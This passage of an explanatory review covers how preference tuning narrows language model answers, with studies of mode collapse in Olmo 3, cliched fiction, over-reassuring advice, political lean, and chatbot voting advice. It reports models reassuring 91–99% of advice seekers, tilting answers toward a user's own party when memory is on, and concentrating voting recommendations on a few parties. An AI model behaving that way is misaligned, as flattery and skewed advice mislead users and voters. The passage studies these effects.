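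Without C in the comparisons, A would have made up 98% of the answers. An option that almost no one wants can thus decide which of two serious ones the model gives to nearly everybody. Raters could also exploit this. If A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall to 80 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students with college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. For the others, that information may determine whether they can afford college. If 80% of users are well-off, answers that leave out the grant are preferred by 4 to 1.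 With β = 0.1, a model that mentioned the grant half the time before tuning would end up mentioning it in about one answer in a million.

Ranking answers by their average benefit to students would favor the one that mentions the grant, because a large gain for a few outweighs a slight annoyance for many. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. They also find that the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if the hidden differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because opinions about one answer depend on income.

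The conflict can also come from the instructions raters are given rather than from differences between people. In one public dataset, raters judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness half, and it scored the harmful response higher for fewer than 4% of prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. When they trained a reward model on both halves, the figure was 25%.

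The comparison with voting is limited because ballots list a fixed set of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of related answers. The model also changes while developers are still collecting judgements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* takes this objection from the researchers Dai and Fleisig. These differences make the Borda result a poor guide to the exact winner among all possible texts, but it is more useful for a short list of distinct answers, such as rival products or policies.

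### How much of this survives in practice?

The formulas describe the result of perfect training. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps, and adjusting a network's answer to one prompt affects its answers to others. Real models often fall short of the predicted extremes, so the formulas are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. For example, GPT-4o gave the letter G in 47% of calls, which is heavily skewed but far below 99.9999%.

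Raters sometimes disagree by mistake rather than because they want different things. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. If a question has a correct answer and each rater has an 80% chance of spotting it, a good assistant should give that answer nearly every time, and amplifying the majority achieves this. But amplifying the majority does harm when the 80/20 split comes from people holding different values. A reward model trained only on the winner of each comparison cannot distinguish these cases.

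Noise can also create a majority where there is none. If people are evenly divided between two products and a developer collects 100 judgements, one product will win at least 55 of them by luck more than a third of the time. At β = 0.1, that product would then get 88% or more of the recommendations. Collecting more judgements makes these chance majorities smaller, but it does not reduce the amplification of a real majority.

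Sinha and colleagues write that most practical methods include a KL penalty, but developers may leave it out. Without it, β is effectively zero, and the optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. The starting model then affects the final shares only through feedback that favours answers it already gave often. Slocum and colleagues' exact formula assumes the penalty, so it no longer applies, but the answers become even more concentrated.

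Supervised fine-tuning on human examples can preserve the variety in those examples, because it aims to match their distribution. If 80% of the examples give one answer and 20% another, a perfectly trained model would give the two answers at the same rates. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. With enough examples, the models' answers repeated about as often as the human answers did. With too few, supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues also cite work finding that some model families lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and others during DPO.

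## How much narrowing has been measured?

Tuned models give less varied answers than the base models they start from, and researchers have tracked this loss of variety across training stages for one model family. Researchers often call the loss mode collapse, meaning that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few options even though others are as good. The apparent size of the loss depends on the measure, and few studies have checked how much people's answers to the same question would vary.

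### Putting a number on variety

When answers come from a short list, such as survey options, the simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. Dividing 1 by it gives an effective number of answers, so four equally common answers have a collision probability of 1/4 and an effective number of 4. Some researchers instead use the exponential of the entropy, which also gives 4 here but gives rare answers more weight. For shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the first formula gives 1.5 and the second 1.9, so effective numbers from different studies may not be comparable.

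An effective number near 2 can mean two equally common answers, or one dominant answer and a few rare ones. It also doesn't show which answers are common. Suppose 80% of buyers prefer product A and 20% prefer B, while a model recommends A 20% of the time and B 80%. The collision probability is 68% in both cases, so by this measure the model's recommendations are exactly as varied as the buyers' preferences, even though the two products' shares are reversed.

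Free-text answers rarely repeat word for word, so researchers compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. One minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers, gives the embedding distance. The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 completely dissimilar ones score 16. But embeddings also reflect subject, length and tone, so two answers that disagree can still have similar embeddings.

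### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models at each stage of training, along with the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses these models to find out at which stage of post-training the models' answers become less varied. It compares 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, fiction and contested topics, using 16 answers to every prompt.

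The versions follow three routes from the same base model:

- Think learns from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct goes through the same three kinds of training with data from more sources, but it starts from the Think model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
- RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

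The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

By the Vendi Score, the 16 answers were worth about 3.4 different ones before tuning and 1.8 after the full Think or Instruct route.

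On the Think route, nearly all the loss of variety came before preference tuning, which had little left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the two teacher models, whose answers cover a narrow range. The teachers had themselves been tuned, so Think may have inherited their narrowing.

Instruct lost 38% of its variety overall, but it started from a model that had already lost 62%, so its own fine-tuning restored some. This is probably because the new examples came from more sources. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two routes differ in starting point as well as data.

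RL-Zero kept its variety even without a KL penalty, probably because all correct answers earned the same reward and training stopped while the models were still getting many problems wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. They also kept nearly all the base model's variety in fiction, where training didn't reward better stories, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety in fiction, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

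Counting distinct phrases would have missed this loss of variety. On story prompts, Think's score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means it was wording much the same story in more ways. Making Think answer without writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety, and it lowered accuracy on hard problems.

All these figures come from sampling at temperature 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, which would probably make its answers more varied than the study's baseline.

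### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, which is not a problem. To separate this effect from the loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all the answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if the distance fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers, and the rest would come from removing errors.

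The share of the loss that came from narrowing among right answers varied widely. It was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. An overall figure such as 62% therefore combines a benefit (fewer wrong answers) with a harm (less variety among right ones), in proportions that depend on the task.

The method needs an answer key, so it cannot be applied to contested political and moral questions, where its results would matter most. Think lost 78% of its embedding distance on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes such questions, and 79% on TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues discuss both as tests of value pluralism, but TruthfulQA asks factual questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Some of the loss there could therefore be welcome, but not all of it was. Taking the most common of the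 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single one, because the models had settled on the misconception on some questions.

The 78% result on PRISM is also less clear than it looks. Karouzos and colleagues used another model to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. By this test, Think's answers still contradicted each other on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept several positions or may just be inconsistent. The researchers could not tell which, and they could not identify which views had become rarer. We can conclude that the answers grew much more alike, but not that 78% of the opinions disappeared or that one political side lost more than the other.

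### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models favour the same answers, so users as a whole see a narrower range than they would if each model had its own favourite. They gave 100 open-ended queries, taken from real chatbot conversations, to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each query from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, they reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

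Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time query with 15 more recent models. They also obtained 2,150 of the original team's responses, from 43 models, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the old ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the old ones, so those responses had one dominant image and many rare ones instead of two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

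This correction should not reassure anyone worried about concentration, because one image with 80% to 90% of the answers is more lopsided than two rivals. The effective number of images also depended heavily on which of the new responses were counted. It was 6.2 over all 750 responses but fell to 1.9 without those that listed several metaphors. That is about what two equal clusters would give, even though the river had 85%.

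The more serious objection is that a similarity above the 0.8 threshold doesn't show that two answers share an idea. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities with those of answers to different prompts, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided that two ideas differed.

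Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of the original study's same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of about 0.8 within each of their own models, much as the first study had.

Neither team has a set of human answers, so we don't know whether people's answers would be more varied. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human responses in a pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

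The two teams also differed over the remedy. As Schaeffer and colleagues quote it, the original paper concluded from the failure of one sampling method that developers would have to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded prompts, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and all five raised embedding diversity. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. Rewording therefore makes the most common idea less frequent without clearly adding new ones. Unless a developer adds such wording behind the scenes, a user who types the plain question is still most likely to get the river.

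The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. It describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional picture, says that its comparison with random pairs is not a matched baseline, and treats training as one part of the solution. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people about answers that people rated similarly. That fits the worry that training favors some answers over equally good ones, but correlations usually fall anyway when ratings cover a narrower range.

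### Reviews, advice and characters called Elias

Other studies compare models' answers with human writing, which shows which way the answers lean as well as how varied they are. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, asked models to review 742 books and compared the results with ten Goodreads reader reviews of each book. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the readers' average scores for individual books spanned the whole range. The averages for Llama-2-chat, now an old model, were mostly above 0.85.

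This lean benefits writers whose books are disliked, because they get praise, while readers deciding whether to buy those books get no warning. Changing the temperature or telling the model to write as a particular person was not enough to correct it. Wu and colleagues accept that narrowing can also help, since models favoured correct and efficient solutions when they wrote code.

Newer models also lean towards reassurance when people ask for personal advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave 1,280 situations from Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model sorted the replies into five approaches, such as constructive reassurance, constructive challenge and neutral practical help. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies were reassuring, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective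 number of approaches was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people.

These figures describe variety across situations, whereas the Olmo study measured variety across repeated answers to one prompt. A model could give the same person the same advice every time and still challenge some people and comfort others. Here the models comforted nearly everyone, so people who needed a challenge lost out. The human replies came from one website, where users had selected them by voting or other means, so they may not represent what most people would say.

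Kumar and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 at each stage. Reassuring replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0%. As on the Think route, the largest shift came before preference tuning. The rise in reassurance appeared with all three judge models they tried, but a fall in overall variety appeared with only one.

Training models on the human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, and they placed the models that imitated humans above the less varied original model in only about a quarter of rankings. When the human reply had challenged someone constructively, more than half of the imitations were harsh and offered no way forward.

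The most striking repetition is in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno (*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, 2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Tell me a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Lighthouses appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the data used to tune Olmo 3, one of the four models. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% at DPO and 10.9% at reinforcement learning. They suggest that training steers models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters and leaves these safe ones. They did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, so their search does not show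 that those stories caused the habit.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 20 models and found that a model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters. When they banned each model's 20 most common names, the top name's share fell to 8%, but new favourites appeared, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma. The share of English names that appear in official records of real names also fell, from 52% to 20%. Blocking an over-recommended brand might likewise lead a model to favour another.

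### Models that vary too much

Models can also be more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues divided each model's collision probability by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means too much repetition and a ratio below 1 means too much variety. On surveys, three of their four chat models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before being fine-tuned on survey answers. For programming problems, they measured the similarity of program structures instead of exact matches. Those ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models were below 1, including Qwen3.5-4B, which had been too repetitive on surveys.

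Some of the models' extra variety may come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed their tests, but the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, and faulty programs can differ in many ways. Even so, the results show that no single figure can describe how narrow a model is, because the same model can be more or less varied than humans.

### Asking for the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could get another view by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can weaken this ability, which they call steerability. They trained copies of three models towards one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group.

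The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. This happened on topics the training had left out, and with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to argue the other side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

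Refusal explained only a small part of this decline. Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of the two answers expressed a given view, and this ability declined at about the same rate. By the end of training, Llama-3.1 could rarely identify or give the right answer for both sides. Brief training on identification alone brought both abilities back above 90% and left the default mostly unchanged. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be simple transfer from one to the other.

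The experiment trained models on one side of one value at a time. This is harsher than the mixed training of commercial chatbots, so the experiment can't show how much steerability commercial chatbots have lost. It does show that counting default answers can miss a loss of steerability. Two models might both favour the individual in 95% of ordinary answers, but only one might be able to make a good case for the group when a user asks for it.

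## Which political views and policies are favoured?

To find out which political views language models favour, researchers have compared models' answers with opinion polls, given models political quizzes, and asked chatbots which party to vote for. The poll comparisons and quizzes usually show that models lean to the left. But the parties that chatbots recommend don't simply follow that lean, and chatbots' policy advice tends to favour whatever is already in place.

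### Polling a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) is the best-known comparison of language models with polls. It introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and compared nine models' answers with those of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. Those models are long out of date, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

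Santurkar and colleagues showed a model the question with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter as the next token, so they did not need to sample answers repeatedly. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Most of the options run in order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should count for less than a distant one. The score therefore uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), the smallest total movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. With N options,

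alignment = 1 − WD ÷ (N − 1)

averaged over the questions. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model always gives the second. Matching them means moving 40% of the answers by one step, 20% by one step and 10% by two, which adds up to 0.8. The score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-003.

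| Group | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, including liberals. Liberals became its closest group because the drop was smallest for them, though people often cite this result as evidence that tuning moved models towards liberals. The closest income group also changed, from people earning under $30,000 for the base model to those earning $100,000 or more for the tuned model.

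The tuned model scored badly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, about 99% of its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, whereas real Democrats' opinions vary far more. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common answer among liberals and moderates rather than the spread of answers within those groups. We would expect this if preference tuning amplifies majority views.

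The groups closest to the tuned OpenAI models also resembled the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since OpenAI has not published who rated its production models. The lean was not uniform, because even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but all the gaps between groups remained.

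### The same test across countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They tested one of Anthropic's models on GlobalOpinionQA, their dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

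One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Even Americans, whose views the model supposedly resembled, were far more divided than the model's answers.

Naming the country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to Russian opinion, while asking the questions in Russian did not. But naming the country sometimes led the model to rely on a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. When told to answer as someone from Russia would, the model gave "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5%. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This is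 evidence that the shift in OpenAI's models is not a general effect of tuning.

### Do the survey answers mean anything?

A model that tends to choose the option labelled A will seem to hold whatever opinion the survey's designers listed first. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 43 models for this tendency in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. All 43 models showed it to a substantial degree.

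The researchers corrected for the effect of option order by asking each question with the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaging the results. In their example, which asks whether a person has given birth in the past year, the model puts about 88% probability on "yes" when "yes" is option A, but only 16% when "no" is option A. The average is 52%, which doesn't match the rate in any real population.

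After this correction, base models chose each answer about equally often on every question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were generally no closer to the census. Even the GPT-4 version that most resembled people was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This undermines claims about which groups a model represents. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, the model will appear to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reanalysed the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and found this pattern in both. The groups that base models had seemed to represent best, such as people on low incomes and political moderates, were those whose answers were closest to an even split.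 The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent poorly, were the furthest from an even split.

The objection is weaker for tuned models. Santurkar and colleagues also shuffled the options and reported that their results held. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could be another artefact, but the opinion-survey results they present come from Llama models, not the OpenAI models that showed the shift. Census questions are also an odd test of opinion, because they ask about personal facts, such as sex and childbirth, that don't apply to a model.

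Near-uniform averages also don't mean that users see a range of views. A model that always picks the first of two options averages a 50–50 split when the order is shuffled, but everyone who sees the question in the same order gets the same answer.

### Forced choices and free answers

Few people give chatbots multiple-choice surveys. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test to examine how much the format matters. This online quiz has 62 statements, with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. It places people on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian.

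Four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a usable answer when they were not told to pick an option. The researchers read 100 unusable answers from across the ten models. In 95% of them the model said it could not hold opinions, and in 63% it argued both sides. Most earlier studies had dealt with this by telling the model to choose. The researchers argue that if a model takes a side only when told to, that side is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

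Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its position on the map by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions. But GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the only two models in this part of the study, stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings.

The two models then wrote freely, for instance in a blog post, but still had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right, but this may not reflect a change of ideology. In a sample of 200 free answers, 79% disagreed with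 the statement, whatever it was. A general tendency to disagree would produce a rightward shift if the statements the models had earlier agreed with were mostly left-wing.

In a narrower defence of the quiz, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that forced choices don't capture free reasoning, but cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different tests. This limited claim seems right. The direction of the lean has been consistent across rewordings and tests, but a model's exact position and its match with particular demographic groups have not. In line with this, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, compared several models with a United Nations climate survey and found no significant bias towards specific demographic groups.

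*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 real survey respondents and compared the predicted answers with the actual ones. The models made American opinion look less diverse than it is. This supports the older finding of narrow answers only indirectly, because the study tested predictions about other people rather than the models' default answers.

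### What readers perceive

A study that did not use the quiz format gives better evidence for the direction of the lean. The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the written answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant.

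OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, despite the company's promises of unbiased output. On average, raters' scores for Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral. So a left-leaning slant is common but avoidable in models trained on internet text. These models date from early 2025 or before, and owners can deliberately change a model's politics. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

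The study judges neutrality by what readers consider neutral. This makes it more relevant to public trust than a quiz score, but it can't be used to check whether an answer left out something important that readers didn't know about.

### Chatbots as voting aids

Voting advice has a clearer benchmark, because a voter's stated views can be checked against party programmes. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that compare a user's views with the parties' positions. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament.

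The Dutch data protection authority announced in *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) that two parties came first in more than 56% of cases: the far-right PVV, led by Geert Wilders, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. The test used equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties, so two parties should have come first in about 13% of cases.

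*Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the chatbots recommended the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Smaller parties and parties near the centre lost out most. The Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB and two others were almost never recommended first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly. Measuring only the average position of the advice on a left–right scale might have missed this, because the average could look fairly balanced.

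Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner of the spectrum. He thought a model picks a party that fits the voter's general direction and "seems like a safe choice", and doesn't distinguish between parties with similar programmes. Similarly, a model at a low temperature gives a slightly more probable answer nearly every time, although the test did not examine what caused the pattern. Fame can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young right-wing party with less media coverage.

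The two favoured parties were also the ones forecasters expected to win the most seats. If the chatbots were following expected popularity, they did so badly. They seldom put D66 first, but it won the election, according to International IDEA, an organisation that monitors democracy.

In a Danish test, models' own quiz answers didn't predict which parties they recommended. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several leading models a questionnaire written for Danish election candidates. According to a University of Copenhagen (2026) news release, all of them landed at the centre or to its left. But when the researchers asked for advice on behalf of invented voters, whose views were based on real candidates' answers, the models over-recommended a left-wing party (the Red–Green Alliance), a centrist one (the Moderates) and a free-market one (Liberal Alliance). Some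 models never gave first place to the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a long-established centre-right party.

Parties that rarely appear in a model's training text may do worst. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the same regulator warned that chatbots ignore local parties (NL Times, 2026).

The number of votes affected depends on how many people follow such advice. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older. So parties that depend on young voters probably lose the most from the skew.

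### Different answers for different voters

The Dutch and Danish tests used invented voters, but a chatbot may draw on a real user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, tested the effect of this memory in the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question from the user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

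Two other AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting is the same, so the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers with the same setting. Memory increased the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It also moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. These results are preliminary.

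The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Usually the answers differed in what they emphasised. Chatbots often avoid making a direct choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude initially declined when a voter in Los Angeles photographed a ballot and asked whom to vote for.

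The midterm audit measured the effect of memory, not ChatGPT's overall lean, so it doesn't show which party gained. If a chatbot tells Democrats and Republicans slightly more of what they already favour, the two shifts could cancel in an audit that adds up all the answers, even though both groups hear fewer objections to their own side. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, found a simpler case of the same tendency, in which answers moved towards the user's ideology when the prompt stated it.

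### A lean towards what already exists

Some political leanings don't fit on a left–right scale. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada put more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy to eleven models. Each question went to at least six of them, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. The university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that when asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% if it was new.

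Suppose officials in 1,000 towns with a congestion charge ask a language model whether to keep it, and officials in 1,000 towns without one ask whether to introduce it. At these rates, the model would say yes to 700 of the first group but only 340 of the second. The same lean towards existing policy would favour keeping a fuel subsidy where one exists. Whether the left or the right benefits therefore depends on existing law.

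A preference for existing policy can be reasonable because people have made plans around it, its effects are better known, and repealing it costs money. Some gap between the two figures is therefore not an error, but nobody has established how large it should be. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, accepts that caution may be good in areas such as proven medical advice.

The results on electric cars are harder to defend in this way, because the researchers compared them with what people buy. The models recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where such cars are common, than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people buy them. This may be because the training text describes earlier years, when fewer people drove electric cars. A user who wants to know what others are choosing now would get an outdated picture,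 although a car's share of sales doesn't measure how good it is.

PsyPost reports similar evidence from moral dilemmas, where models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that the equivalent answer was "yes". This tendency could lower approval of every plan in the Waterloo study, but it wouldn't by itself explain why new plans received so much less approval than old ones.

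This lean benefits established suppliers and people who gain from current rules. In the Waterloo study, that would include makers of petrol cars and gas boilers. Newer competitors, campaigners for reform and anyone badly served by current arrangements lose. An earlier study of chatbots' climate proposals, described in The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, found that the proposals stressed the responsibility of government and played down that of businesses and investors. Firms that would face the cost of larger changes have reason to welcome such answers.

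These findings seem inconsistent with the quiz results. Santurkar and colleagues cite two studies in which tuned models often took pro-environmental positions. A model can apparently answer that climate action is important and still advise a household to keep its gas boiler. Testing a model's advice is therefore a better way to learn its effect on policy than asking for its views.

### Does a lean change anyone's mind?

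A lean matters more if it changes what users believe. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two studies, by Potter and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues (2025), as evidence that talking to a chatbot may sway voters. Australian research on climate sceptics found weaker effects. Conversations with ChatGPT changed some of their views, but the changes were small and inconsistent and tended to fade, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*

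A whole conversation about climate change is a much stronger influence than a difference in emphasis worth 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, so results from such conversations do not apply directly to the slant in everyday answers.

But very small effects can matter in elections. Suppose five million voters consult a chatbot that leans the same way for all of them, and one in 500 switches from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 switches change the margin by 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close state. An experiment that compared the votes of people who had and hadn't used the chatbot would need nearly a million people in each group to detect such a change reliably. So a small or null result in an ordinary experiment can't rule out an effect of this size.

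### Balance and accuracy

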